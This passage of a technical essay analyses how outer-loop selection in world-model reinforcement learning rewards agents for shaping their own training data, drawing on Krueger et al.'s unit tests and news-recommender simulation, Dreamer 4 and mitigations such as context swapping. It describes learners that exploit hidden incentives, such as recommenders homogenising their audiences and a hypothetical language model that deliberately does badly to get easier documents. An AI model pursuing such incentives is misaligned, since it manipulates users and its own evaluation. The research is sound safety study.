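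The *LunarLander* runs show the danger of trusting imagined return. Smolyanskiy and Shock compared the model's predicted return for the planner's actions with its predicted return for the human pilots' actions from the same states. The planner's predicted advantage averaged between 59 and 64 in every run, whether or not the real return had collapsed, so this measure would not have distinguished good models from bad ones. In the worst collapse, the predicted return near the ground doubled while the real return fell to −17, so a developer choosing by that prediction would have preferred the failing model. In Khassanov's maze, too, imagined reward rose during training while the test return stayed close to zero.

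Adding a penalty for unrealistic predictions makes imagined return a safer score, but it doesn't make the preferred model accurate. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, use a joint objective of the kind described earlier. It combines predicted reward with the term $\ln(p/q)$, where $p$ is the true probability of a transition and $q$ is the model's. They prove that this objective never exceeds the logarithm of the real expected return. They also prove that the best model for it gives each trajectory $\tau$ a probability

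$$q^*(\tau)\;\propto\;p(\tau)\,R(\tau),$$

so trajectories with a high return $R$ seem more likely than they are.

Suppose that a full box is worth 2, an empty one is worth 1, and the box is full 20% of the time. The preferred model then assigns a full box a probability of $0.4/(0.4+0.8)=1/3$. Its uncorrected imagined return is about 1.33, while the real average is 1.2. The corrected score is exactly $\ln 1.2$, the log of the real average. Eysenbach and colleagues intend the model to be optimistic, because optimism can help the agent explore. An outer loop that ranked models by the corrected score could therefore estimate the return correctly and still select a model that overestimates how often the box is full.

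## When an outer loop rewards shaping the training data

An outer loop can favour anything that raises an agent's score, including good training data. Since the policy gathers the data, a loop that compares whole stretches of training may favour a policy because of how its behaviour affected later data. Training then selects for the policy's influence on its data, which would otherwise be a side effect.

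### What a policy update leaves out

An ordinary policy update makes an action more probable according to the discounted rewards that followed it, as Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* explains. The count usually stops at the end of the episode. But the experience also goes into the buffer, where it changes the next world model and the next policy, and through them the next return. If $R_k$ is the return in round $k$ of training,

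$$\frac{d(R_k+R_{k+1})}{d\theta_k}=\underbrace{\frac{\partial R_k}{\partial\theta_k}}_{\text{ordinary update}}+\underbrace{\frac{\partial R_{k+1}}{\partial\phi_{k+1}}\frac{d\phi_{k+1}}{d\theta_k}}_{\text{through the next model}}+\underbrace{\frac{\partial R_{k+1}}{\partial\theta_{k+1}}\frac{d\theta_{k+1}}{d\theta_k}}_{\text{through the next policy}} .$$

The ordinary update uses only the first term, except when episodes are long, the model learns during them, and the policy trains on real returns. Later rewards in an episode then reflect the changed model, and the update credits those rewards to earlier actions.

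Some researchers have put missing terms back on purpose. MAML is a method that looks for a starting policy which a few updates can adapt to a new task. Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, point out that optimising its objective directly ignores how the first samples affect the update. If $\bar\tau$ is the early experience, $U(\theta,\bar\tau)$ the updated policy and $\tau$ what that policy does next, the full gradient is the average of

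$$R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{U(\theta,\bar\tau)}(\tau)\;+\;R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\bar\tau).$$

The first term is MAML. The second credits the early experience with the return obtained *after* the update, not with the reward obtained while gathering it. *MAME* (2019) notes that without this term, the policy isn't trained to gather experience that helps it adapt. In a grid world where each new task changes the rules, adding the term made learning faster, though MAML eventually reached a similar score. Stadie and colleagues had hoped the term would improve exploration, but they leave open whether better exploration caused the gain.

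An outer loop like population-based training needs no such formula because it compares scores after a period of learning. Any effect on the score therefore influences selection, including effects that come from changes in the training data.

### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) examined what happens when an outer loop of this kind is added to a learner meant to ignore the future. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change that a learner's own behaviour causes in its inputs. The shift may be welcome, as when a collision-warning system that works well makes collisions rarer in its own data.

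An incentive for some behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner would come to behave that way more often than by chance, given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* otherwise. It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way. A learner that is too small, too briefly trained or unlucky may fail to pursue a revealed incentive. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two very simple environments, which they call unit tests, where a learner should easily pursue any incentive revealed to it.

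Hiding an incentive also doesn't forbid the behaviour it would encourage. A news recommender with no incentive to change its readers' opinions may still change them by showing readers a good argument, and the designers may not want to prevent that.

### A predictor that can make its task easier

The first test is a prediction problem without inputs. At each step the learner predicts two numbers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and its loss is the squared error. Both have a mean of 0, so the best prediction for the current step is always $(0,0)$. The variance of $y_2$ is 1. The variance of $y_1$ is $\sigma^2$, unless the learner's last prediction for $y_2$ was above 0.5, in which case $y_1$ is exactly 0 and easy to predict.

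A prediction just above 0.5 adds 0.25 to the expected loss now and removes $\sigma^2$ from the loss at the next step, so it lowers the long-run loss if $\sigma^2>0.25$. A learner that follows the gradient of its current loss will still settle at $(0,0)$, because that gradient includes the increase now but not the reduction at the next step.

Performative prediction, the study of models that change the population they predict, has terms for the two solutions. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) writes $\mathcal D(\theta)$ for the data that result from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. A model is performatively *stable* if it is the best fit to the data it brings about, and performatively *optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that other model would bring about. In the unit test, $(0,0)$ is stable but not optimal when $\sigma^2>0.25$. If repeated retraining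 on the latest data converges, it converges to a stable model. An outer loop that compares models by each one's loss on the data it brings about pushes towards an optimal one.

Krueger and colleagues found roughly this. Ordinary gradient descent almost never failed the test. When they added population-based training and used the loss on the last step of each interval as the score, large populations often learned to predict more than 0.5.

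### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

In the second test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current choice and its previous one.

| Reward | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Compared with cooperating, defecting always adds 1/2 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. An agent that always defects therefore gets −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The designers have set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should care only about the current reward, and they want it to defect. Cooperation would mean the agent is giving up current reward to improve its own future situation.

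The agent's policy is a single number, the probability $p$ of cooperating. Once $p$ has settled, the average reward per step is

$$\underbrace{p}_{\text{from the last action}}-\underbrace{\tfrac12\,p}_{\text{from this action}}-\tfrac12=\frac{p-1}{2}.$$

The Reinforce policy update, which gives no weight to later rewards, depends only on the middle term and lowers $p$, but selection compares whole scores, which rise with $p$.

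Without an outer loop, the agents learned to defect. With population-based training they often cooperated, and they did so more in larger populations (Krueger and colleagues tried 10, 100 and 1,000) and with shorter intervals between rounds of selection. A larger population is more likely to contain a few unusually cooperative agents that selection can copy. A shorter interval means more rounds of selection, and less time between them for the inner loop to train agents to defect.

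### Failures when selection follows every step

Cooperation appeared even when selection took place after every step and scored only that step's reward, so the outer loop's horizon was no longer than the inner loop's. Krueger and colleagues propose two mechanisms. The first, that an outer loop can optimise over a longer period, can't apply here. The second is a correlation between an agent's policy and its situation. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so it tends to be in the better row of the table, and selection rewards it for being there.

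They illustrate this with five agents that always cooperate. If one agent switches to defection, it gets a reward of 1/2, and selection replaces another agent with a copy of it. The copy then also gets 1/2, but the original gets −1/2 because it defected last time. If we extend the example, keeping each agent in its own environment, both defectors soon get −1/2, and selection replaces them one at a time with cooperators. Defection doesn't spread because each defector benefits from it only once.

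Two control experiments separate the mechanisms. In the first, Reinforce replaced population-based training as the outer loop and maximised the total reward over the interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step, as expected from the first mechanism.

The second control used Q-learning without an outer loop. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. The agent gave no weight to later rewards and acted randomly in 10% of steps. It cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, and most of the time in 10 of 30 runs overall. To do so, it needed to start with one artificial memory of defecting twice and as though it had just cooperated. Without a start of this kind, it always learned to defect.

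The averages explain how this can happen. An agent that mostly defects is usually in the top row of the table, so its estimate for defection is about $0.95\times(-\tfrac12)+0.05\times\tfrac12=-0.45$. Its estimate for cooperation is close to −1, so it keeps defecting. An agent that mostly cooperates gets 1/2 when it occasionally defects, which raises its estimate for defection until it switches. The next few defections earn −1/2 each, which lowers the estimate until it switches back. In the failed runs, both estimates stayed near −0.07, and the behaviour persisted when Krueger and colleagues extended the runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps.

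The controls show that either mechanism is enough to cause cooperation in some algorithm, but not how much each contributes under population-based training with longer intervals. The Q-learning result also reflects a weaker kind of optimisation, since the agent credits its current action with the effects of its previous one.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy, which removes the benefit of investing in one's own situation. They run $N$ learners in $N$ copies of the environment and move every learner to a different copy at each step. A learner that cooperates then improves the situation of whichever learner enters that copy next. In the formula above, the term $p$ now comes from another learner's behaviour, so selection within the population no longer favours the learner that cooperates. If there are more learners than steps in an interval, no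 learner returns to a copy before the next round of selection.

In both unit tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, and none of the Q-learning agents cooperated most of the time. The main exception was a population of 10 with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

It didn't work in a more complicated simulation of a news service, where each of 20 recommenders had its own audience of ten types of reader and predicted which of ten types of article a reader would choose. Showing one type of reader an article at the top made that type more interested in similar articles. Readers who liked the top article also came back more often, and the others gradually left. A recommender could therefore become more accurate by learning about its readers, by changing their interests, or by driving away those who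 were hard to predict.

Krueger and colleagues compared 20 trials with population-based training to 20 without it, using the same random seeds. Every ten steps, population-based training selected recommenders by accuracy and copied only their weights. This made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made the audience and its interests change faster, and the interests changed more in total. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader.

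Among recommenders of equal accuracy, those under selection caused less shift than the others at low accuracy and more only above 60%. The paper suggests that only fairly strong predictors can exploit the incentive. But a more uniform audience is easier to predict, so accuracy is partly a result of the shift, and the threshold doesn't reflect skill alone. Audiences in the simulation also shift under any algorithm, so it can show only that selection increases the shift. Even that result depended on starting with a roughly even mix of readers and on audiences changing faster than interests.

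Context swapping had no significant effect on the speed or extent of the shift under selection, and without selection it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues explain that the audiences grow apart, so what a recommender learns from one may be wrong for the next. The method relies on the copies of the environment staying similar, which is hard to ensure when the learners' behaviour changes them.

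### Easy data and flattering data

None of these experiments used an agent that plans or trains its policy with a world model, so applying their results to world models is an inference. The predicted effect depends on how the outer loop computes its score.

If the score is the world model's prediction loss on data the agent itself has recently gathered, the loop favours policies that stay where prediction is easy. The half-cheetah agents that kept falling over in the same way would score well. *In-Loop Meta-Learning with Gradient-Alignment Reward* (2021) gives the same reason for not choosing training data by the model's own loss, since doing so would favour a particularly easy data distribution. A LessWrong post, *non myopia stories*, describes a hypothetical language model whose performance decides which documents it trains on next. Such a model might do better overall by doing badly at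 first, so that it gets easier documents.

If the score instead depends on what the model believes, the loop can favour *flattering* data, which pushes those beliefs towards higher scores. Suppose the cleaning robot's reward is its believed probability that a room is clean, and its model uses one probability, 0.6, for both the kitchen (clean 30% of the time) and the bedroom (90%). If looking in the bedroom uses energy that lowers the reward by 0.4, a look gives an average reward of $0.9-0.4=0.5$. Not looking gives 0.6, so the policy update discourages looking. But if each look moves the model's probability 1% of the way towards the result, it raises that probability by 0.003 on average. Over 1,000 rooms in later episodes that the robot doesn't inspect, this adds 3 to the total reward, which outweighs the 0.1 lost by looking, as long as nothing else changes the probability.

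In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive to inspect the bedroom is hidden from the policy update but revealed to an outer loop that scores the later episodes. This is true even though every look is genuine, the model is fitted to the actual results, and the stop-gradient is in place. The same outer loop would penalise looks in the kitchen, which lower the shared probability. It would do so even if the policy trained only on imagined rollouts, where looking appears neither to raise nor to lower the expected belief. Training on imagined rollouts therefore protects the model from this incentive only as long as no outer loop selects by the belief-based rewards that the robot actually receives.

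When the outer loop uses an independent score, such as the owner's count of rooms that are really clean, a robot gains nothing directly from overestimating how many rooms are clean. Selection may then favour a robot that spends time looking in the kitchen, because this improves its later cleaning. In that case a good learner should shape its own data, which is what Stadie and colleagues were trying to encourage. Selecting on this score can still leave the model wrong about places that don't affect cleaning.

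### How much an outer loop can accomplish

The forum post argues that gradient descent can reinforce only what helps within an episode, while an outer loop can also select for what helps across episodes. In its example, 100 stamp-collecting agents update their weights every 10 days, and every 50 days the best 50 replace the worst 50. A commenter adds that the inner algorithm can be one that plans with a model. Population-based training can tune the hyperparameters of a game-playing program that plans this way, or even train its weights. The program still plans as before and optimises the reward for winning, whatever the outer loop.

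Another commenter objects that selection produces agents that behave in ways that earned reward in the past, not necessarily agents that work out how to get the most reward. This matters less for a world model than it might seem, because the bedroom habit would distort the model's probability whether or not the robot understood why the habit earned reward.

A more practical limit is the strength of selection. The post itself doubts whether ordinary tuning by engineers involves enough selection to produce such behaviour. Suppose that a data-shaping habit adds a quarter of a standard deviation to the score, for example 5 points where scores vary by 20. With the rule that replaces the bottom fifth of agents with copies of the top fifth, the share $x$ of agents with the habit grows each round by about

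$$0.56\times0.25\times x(1-x)=0.14\,x(1-x).$$

If 5% of the population has the habit, one round raises that share to about 5.7%. Reaching 95% takes about 42 rounds if inner training doesn't remove the habit first, and in a small population the habit may disappear by chance long before then. The prisoner's dilemma is a far easier case, because settled cooperators and defectors differ by 1/2 per step with hardly any noise.

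A shorter interval between selections can help or hurt, depending on how soon the benefit appears. In the unit tests, the benefit arrives one step later, so frequent selection can only help. Changes in a world model's data, however, may take thousands of updates to affect the return. Doulazmi and colleagues argue that the interval determines how far ahead population-based training optimises. *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning* (2021) makes a similar point about outer loops that use derivatives, which evaluate only a fixed number of updates and ignore the learning that follows. A loop that selects every few minutes might therefore remove policies that give up immediate return for better data later. Repeated selection may partly compensate, because a line of copies survives only if it keeps improving. *Population-Based Evolution Optimizes a Meta-Learning Objective* (Frans, 2021) argues that this is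 why evolution in changing conditions favours the capacity to learn.

### Later work

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger has published code that replicates parts of the prisoner's dilemma experiment, but no one seems to have published a version of the unit tests with a world model. The most similar existing setups each have part of that structure.

*Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026) uses an outer loop to shape an agent's belief about how its environment behaves. An inner loop updates the belief from past interactions, and the outer loop differentiates through those updates to make the belief informative for the policy. The outer loop's score is the probability that the policy gives to a recorded action, not the return, and it doesn't reward the agent for gathering different data.

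In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) explicitly reward a language model for the training data it writes. The model reads a passage and writes statements that follow from it. A copy of the model trains on both, then answers questions without seeing the passage. The outer loop reinforces statements that lead to better answers. Accuracy rose from 39.7% before this outer training to 47.0% after two rounds, slightly above the 46.3% obtained with statements from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. The model learned to write data that raised its later score even though the training algorithm treats the reward as a constant when it differentiates, which amounts to a stop-gradient.

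The model did not write the questions, so it could score well only by learning what the passage contained. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own questions where none exist. The model could then raise its score without learning more of the passage, by writing questions that its own statements make easy to answer.

Population-based training was rare in the post-training of language models until recently. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) train eight learners in parallel and let weak ones copy the weights of strong ones. The settings that vary include which tasks a learner samples and replays, so the outer loop directly selects how the training data are chosen. On all four of their benchmarks, the population did better than eight independent learners with the same computing budget.

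Two features of that design limit the unwanted kind of selection. First, the scores come from a fixed validation set that no learner can make easier, unlike the audiences of the news recommenders. Second, because the scores are noisy, a learner copies another only if it trails the best one by more than a set margin. Xu and colleagues chose the margin to keep the population varied, but it also means a habit with a small effect on the score will rarely trigger a replacement by itself.

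## Ways to weaken the influence and what they cost

Developers can train the world model on existing recordings, then train the policy entirely on experience the model generates. The agent's own reward then can't affect which data the model learns from, because the agent collects none. But without collecting new data, the agent can't discover its own mistakes.

### Learning from recordings

Dreamer 4 is a large-scale example. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, used 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft, and the agent never acted in the game during training. Training has three phases:

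1. The world model learns to predict video from earlier frames and the player's actions.
2. Training adds outputs for the policy and the reward. The policy learns to imitate players who completed one of 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting an iron pickaxe.
3. The policy practises on imagined rollouts to raise the predicted reward, while the network that makes the predictions stays frozen.

Freezing the network gives up little, since training all of it in the third phase brought only small additional benefits. However, reward still reaches the shared layers in the second phase through reward prediction, as in the earlier Dreamer agents.

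Hafner and colleagues also kept successes from dominating the model's training data. Half of the training sequences are sampled evenly from all the recordings, and the other half show a player completing a task. The policy imitates only the successful half, while the model's prediction loss uses only the evenly sampled half, "to avoid optimistic generations". In the box example, where 20% of boxes hold a reward, training the model on both halves would raise its estimate to 60% if every box in the successful half were full.

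The agent played 1,000 one-hour games, each starting with an empty inventory. It made a stone pickaxe in 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. Before the third phase, the same policy made an iron pickaxe in 17% of games and never found a diamond, so practice in imagination improved on imitation. Experienced players, however, find a diamond in 20 minutes on average.

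The model still makes errors. A person who tried 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, succeeded at 14. But the model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and inventory items were sometimes unclear or changed over time. If the policy learned to exploit such a change, training would not correct it, because the policy doesn't play the real game during training. Hafner and colleagues suggest adding small amounts of corrective online data in future work.

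A fixed dataset also reflects the goals of whoever made it. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), which made the recordings, paid players $20 an hour and at first asked them to play normally. Later it asked for specific tasks, such as collecting as much wood as possible, building a basic house in 10 minutes, or making a diamond pickaxe in 20. Changing Dreamer 4's reward wouldn't change these recordings, but players with other goals would have produced different ones.

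A world model can do poorly in places its training recordings leave out. Hafner and colleagues found this when they trained a model only on Minecraft's ordinary landscapes and started it from a frame of the Nether, an underworld of lava and red rock. They then added videos of the Nether and a third region, the End, without the players' key presses. By one measure of image accuracy, the model gained 76% of the benefit that knowing all the actions would have brought. Developers might therefore broaden coverage easily with video that lacks recorded actions, although someone must still have gone to those places and filmed them.

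### Guarding a fixed model against its own policy

A common safeguard is to keep the policy close to the behaviour in the recordings. Dreamer 4's third phase penalises the policy for departing from its earlier imitation of the players. *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026) tested how tight such a limit should be for simulated robots. The policy consistently did better than imitation with a moderate limit, but worse with a loose one. The drawback of this safeguard is that the agent can't go far beyond what the people in the recordings did.

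Many recordings of robots contain only successful demonstrations, which poses a further problem. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) reports that after a model was fine-tuned on successes alone, its predictions looked like successes for 90% of failures on a physical robot arm. Altering the actions in successful demonstrations by varying amounts, carrying out the altered actions, and training on the results reduced this to 33%.

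The altered actions also worked better than the same number of fresh failures by the robot's own policy. The gap between the predicted values of successes and failures was 0.124 with the altered actions and 0.014 with the fresh failures. So corrective data doesn't have to come from the agent, which is encouraging for a designer who wants to keep reward from influencing the model. The altered actions probably worked better because each altered attempt closely resembles a success except for the action, so the model has to use the action to predict the result.

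*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) shows that a video model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations can still generate realistic failures, such as a robot arm stopping short of its target. But the evidence consists of example rollouts, so it doesn't show how often the model would miss a failure.

The other option is to let the agent collect some of the data used to correct the model. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, which feeds the updated policy's experience back into the model because a fixed simulator fails most often in states that a changed policy visits. In Chen's experiments, self-gathered data equal to a tenth of the buffer largely restored performance. But the policy that gathers this data has learned from reward, so reward again influences the model through data collection.

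### A separate policy for exploration

Another approach is to gather data with a separate exploration policy, as some of Chen's agents did. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, introduced the method those agents used, Plan2Explore, in which the reward is the disagreement among five small networks. Each network learns to predict the encoding of the next image from the current state and action. They start from different random weights and see the data in a different order, so their predictions usually differ where they have had little training. If $f_k$ is the prediction of network $k$ and $\bar f$ is the average, the reward is the variance

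$$r_{\text{explore}}(s,a)=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\big(f_k(s,a)-\bar f(s,a)\big)^2 .$$

The exploration policy trains on imagined rollouts, so it can steer the agent toward unvisited places where disagreement is expected. The agent's experience there enters the buffer, and training on it reduces the disagreement.

Disagreement is a better exploration reward than prediction error when the environment is random. Suppose the five networks estimate the box's chance of a reward at 0, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Opening it then gives an exploration reward of 0.025. After many openings, all five estimates approach 20% and the exploration reward approaches zero. If the exploration reward were the squared prediction error, it would stay at about 0.16 per opening, because nobody can predict what a particular box holds.

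The method can miss errors that all five networks share. Five straight lines fitted to plenty of data from $y=x^2$ on $[0,1]$ would all predict about 1.83 at $x=2$, where the true value is 4. Their almost perfect agreement would leave the exploration policy with no incentive to go there. Neural networks are more flexible and usually differ more away from their data, but they can still agree on a wrong prediction.

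Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on 20 control tasks with camera images. The agent first explored without task reward, then learned a new policy for each task inside the finished world model. These policies did almost as well as a Dreamer agent that received the task reward from the start.

A comparison on the simulated cheetah shows how a task reward can narrow a model. One model learned from the data of a Dreamer agent rewarded for running forward, and another learned from Plan2Explore's data. Policies for running backward and for flipping in either direction did well inside the Plan2Explore model. Inside the Dreamer model, they did about as badly as policies that relied on randomly gathered data. The experiment used three seeds and compared scores rather than predictions, but the difference was clear on all three new tasks.

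The main drawback is that the agent collects experience that doesn't contribute to a task. In one set of tests, the agent explored for 1,000 episodes, then needed another 100 to 150 with the task reward to become competitive with Dreamer. Sekar and colleagues also found that a larger world model helped. Chen's robot-arm experiments showed that purely exploratory data can contain too little that is relevant to hard tasks. A physical robot could also break in some of the unfamiliar situations it explores.

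### A minimum rate for every action

A designer can instead require the policy to take every action with at least some minimum probability in every state. Suppose the household robot has a neglected action at the taps and takes it on 1% of its visits. The expected number of visits needed for 100 samples is

$$\frac{100}{0.01}=10{,}000,$$

give or take about 1,000. If the robot comes to the taps ten times a day, that takes about two years and nine months.

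Trying the neglected action more often produces the data sooner but doesn't reduce the reward lost per sample. If the robot loses 5 units of reward each time it tries the action, it loses 500 units collecting 100 samples, whatever the rate. At a rate of 10%, it needs about 1,000 visits to collect them, compared with about 10,000 at 1%. For an action such as jumping down the stairs, the total loss may be unacceptable outside a simulator.

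Minimum rates also become impractical when there are many possible actions. A policy can guarantee a rate of 1% to at most 100 actions. The Minecraft agents in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* choose among 8,641 action combinations, not counting mouse movement, so a policy can guarantee each one a rate of at most about 0.012%. At that rate, the agent acts uniformly at random and still needs about 864,000 visits to a state to collect 100 samples of one combination. A minimum rate also doesn't help much with places that the agent can reach only through a long series of unusual actions.

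### Correcting data that the agent has already gathered

Importance weighting multiplies the loss of each training example by $\mu(s,a)/D(s,a)$, where $\mu$ is the mix of states and actions on which someone wants good predictions. In the earlier straight-line example, 90% of the data comes from $[1,2]$ and 10% from $[0,1]$. If both intervals matter equally, each point from $[1,2]$ gets a weight of $0.5/0.9\approx0.56$ and each point from $[0,1]$ gets a weight of $0.5/0.1=5$.

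| Mean squared error of the line | On $[0,1]$ | On $[1,2]$ |
|---|---|---|
| Without weights | 0.285 | 0.039 |
| With weights | 0.089 | 0.089 |

The weights reduce the error in the neglected interval by about two thirds but more than double the error in the other interval. They also make the result depend more on a few examples. 1,000 points weighted this way carry about as much information as 360 equally weighted points, by a standard rule of thumb.

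The hot stove effect requires other corrections, because there the number of samples depends on what the earlier ones showed. Nie and colleagues tested three of them on bandit problems:

- *Data splitting* draws two samples each time the agent chooses an option. The first guides later choices and the second goes into the estimate, so good or bad luck in the estimate can't affect how often the agent returns.
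- *Propensity weighting* divides each payoff by the probability $p_t$ that the rule would choose that option in that round. An option with true mean $u$ contributes $p_t\cdot u/p_t=u$ per round on average, whatever the earlier payoffs were.
- *Conditional likelihood* looks for the true means that best explain the payoffs, given the choices the agent made. It requires knowing the rule for choosing, and Nie and colleagues also add random noise to the choices.

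The table gives their results for epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1, as ranges over four set-ups. The squared error is relative to that of the ordinary average.

| Correction | Share of the bias left | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Data splitting | None | 123–135% |
| Propensity weighting | None | 244–399% |
| Conditional likelihood | 2–9% | 52–94% |

Removing the bias can make the typical estimate worse. Data splitting leaves only half the samples for estimation. If the less favoured of two options is chosen 5% of the time, propensity weighting multiplies each of its payoffs by 20, so a single unusual payoff can dominate the estimate.

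None of these methods works without data. If the agent never takes an action, reweighting has no examples to use, and calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. After 1,000 rounds of greedy choice, data splitting still left 90–95% of the original squared error, because an option that the agent abandons early has few samples in either half.

Conditional likelihood reduced that error to about 1%, but much of the reduction came from the added noise. With true means of 1 and 0.75, Nie and colleagues' formula implies that the noisy rule would choose the better option only about 56% of the time once its estimates were accurate. That much exploration lowers reward by about 0.11 units per round compared with always choosing the better option. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that data splitting and conditional likelihood require changes to how the agent gathers data, so neither can repair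 an existing replay buffer.

### Choosing models without looking at the return

None of these measures reduces reward's influence through model selection. If developers train 100 models on the same recordings and keep the one whose agent scores best, reward still influences which errors the chosen model has. They can avoid this by ranking the models on prediction error, provided that reward doesn't influence what is in the test set. If each model is tested on its own agent's recent episodes, the ranking favours models whose agents stay where prediction is easy.

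Developers fix a reward-independent test set in advance and gather it without reference to the task reward. For example, *Learning to See through Action* (2026) mainly uses images from an independently created set to evaluate a robot that gathers data out of curiosity. Developers can then compare all candidates on the same test, which no candidate can make easier.

Hafner and colleagues developed Dreamer 4's world model in much this way. They trained each version for 48 hours and had it generate 1,024 videos of 20 seconds, with a fixed imitation policy choosing the actions. They then measured how much the videos, as a group, differed from held-out recordings. This distance fell from 306 to 57 over successive design changes. The comparison did not use the agent's return, but the held-out recordings came from the same group of players, so it still favours models that reproduce what those players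 chose to do.

Scores that combine many episodes can also hide important errors. *WorldFailBench* (2026) found that world models could match the success rates of robot policies fairly well and still be wrong about which failures occurred or when. Evaluations should therefore compare individual predictions with what happened, using a test set that includes failures.

However, the most accurate model may be useless for control, as the *LunarLander* runs showed. One compromise is to use return only to exclude poor agents. Suppose a developer discards the worse half of 100 agents by return, then picks the model with the lowest prediction error from the rest. If a belief error is correlated 0.1 with return, discarding the worse half shifts it by only 0.08σ on average, compared with 0.25σ for choosing the agent with the highest return. But if prediction error and return are unrelated, the chosen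 agent's expected return is 0.8 standard deviations above the mean instead of 2.5.

Developers can also tune the settings on one group of runs and then train new runs with new seeds for the final evaluation. As with data splitting, luck in the first group can't inflate the score in the second. If they also keep one of the new runs without using return to choose it, they discard the errors specific to the winning run's weights. For example, if the settings account for a quarter of the 0.25σ shift, about 0.06σ remains in the new run. This method takes more computing time and discards weights that may have been unusually good. Such weights seem to explain part of the success of Zhang's half-cheetah agents.

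Making fewer comparisons is cheaper but less effective. Choosing the best of 10 agents instead of the best of 100 reduces the shift in a belief by 39%, and it reduces the expected gain in return by the same 39%, because both are proportional to $m_K$. It helps more in population-based training, where shifts can accumulate over many rounds. (Context swapping addresses only selection for shaping later data, and it failed when the audiences in the news simulation grew apart.)

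### How much influence is worth keeping

Some influence of reward is useful, since a model that is indifferent to the task may waste capacity on irrelevant detail. The value-aware losses described earlier take this argument to its extreme. Wei and colleagues give the example of a method by Farahmand and colleagues, which trains the model by

$$\min_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim D}\;\max_V\Big|V(s')-\mathbb{E}_{s''\sim p_\phi(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[V(s'')\big]\Big|^2 .$$

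The loss compares the value of the real next state with the average value of the predicted next states. Since nobody knows the true value function in advance, training minimises this difference for the value function $V$ that makes it largest. In a small environment where the model could represent only coarse detail, this method produced better value estimates and a higher return than maximising the likelihood of the data.

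Indifference can make a straight-line model less accurate where the agent works. A line fitted only to $[1,2]$ has a mean squared error of 0.0056 there, while the line that treats both intervals equally has 0.089, or 16 times as much. An agent that will only ever work in $[1,2]$ gets no benefit in exchange for the larger error. With the squared term added, the model fits both intervals perfectly, so indifference adds no error. The objection is therefore strongest for small models and fixed tasks.

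Dreamer 4 provides some evidence that learning to predict everything isn't wasteful in a large model. A policy that learned from scratch to imitate successful players made an iron pickaxe in 0.6% of games. When imitation started from the world model, which had trained on all the recordings, the policy made one in 17% of games. The second policy had more data and training, but most of that extra training was video prediction without regard to any task.

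A designer can let reward determine how often a state and action appear in training, but not which of their results appear. Reward then influences where the model is accurate without influencing which outcomes it expects. It also helps to spread part of each batch evenly over all states and actions. If that part is a tenth of the batch, the average error over all states and actions is at most ten times the average training error, by the bound given earlier. The other nine tenths can follow the task. Even coverage still requires data from every state and action, including those that a policy trained on the task would avoid.
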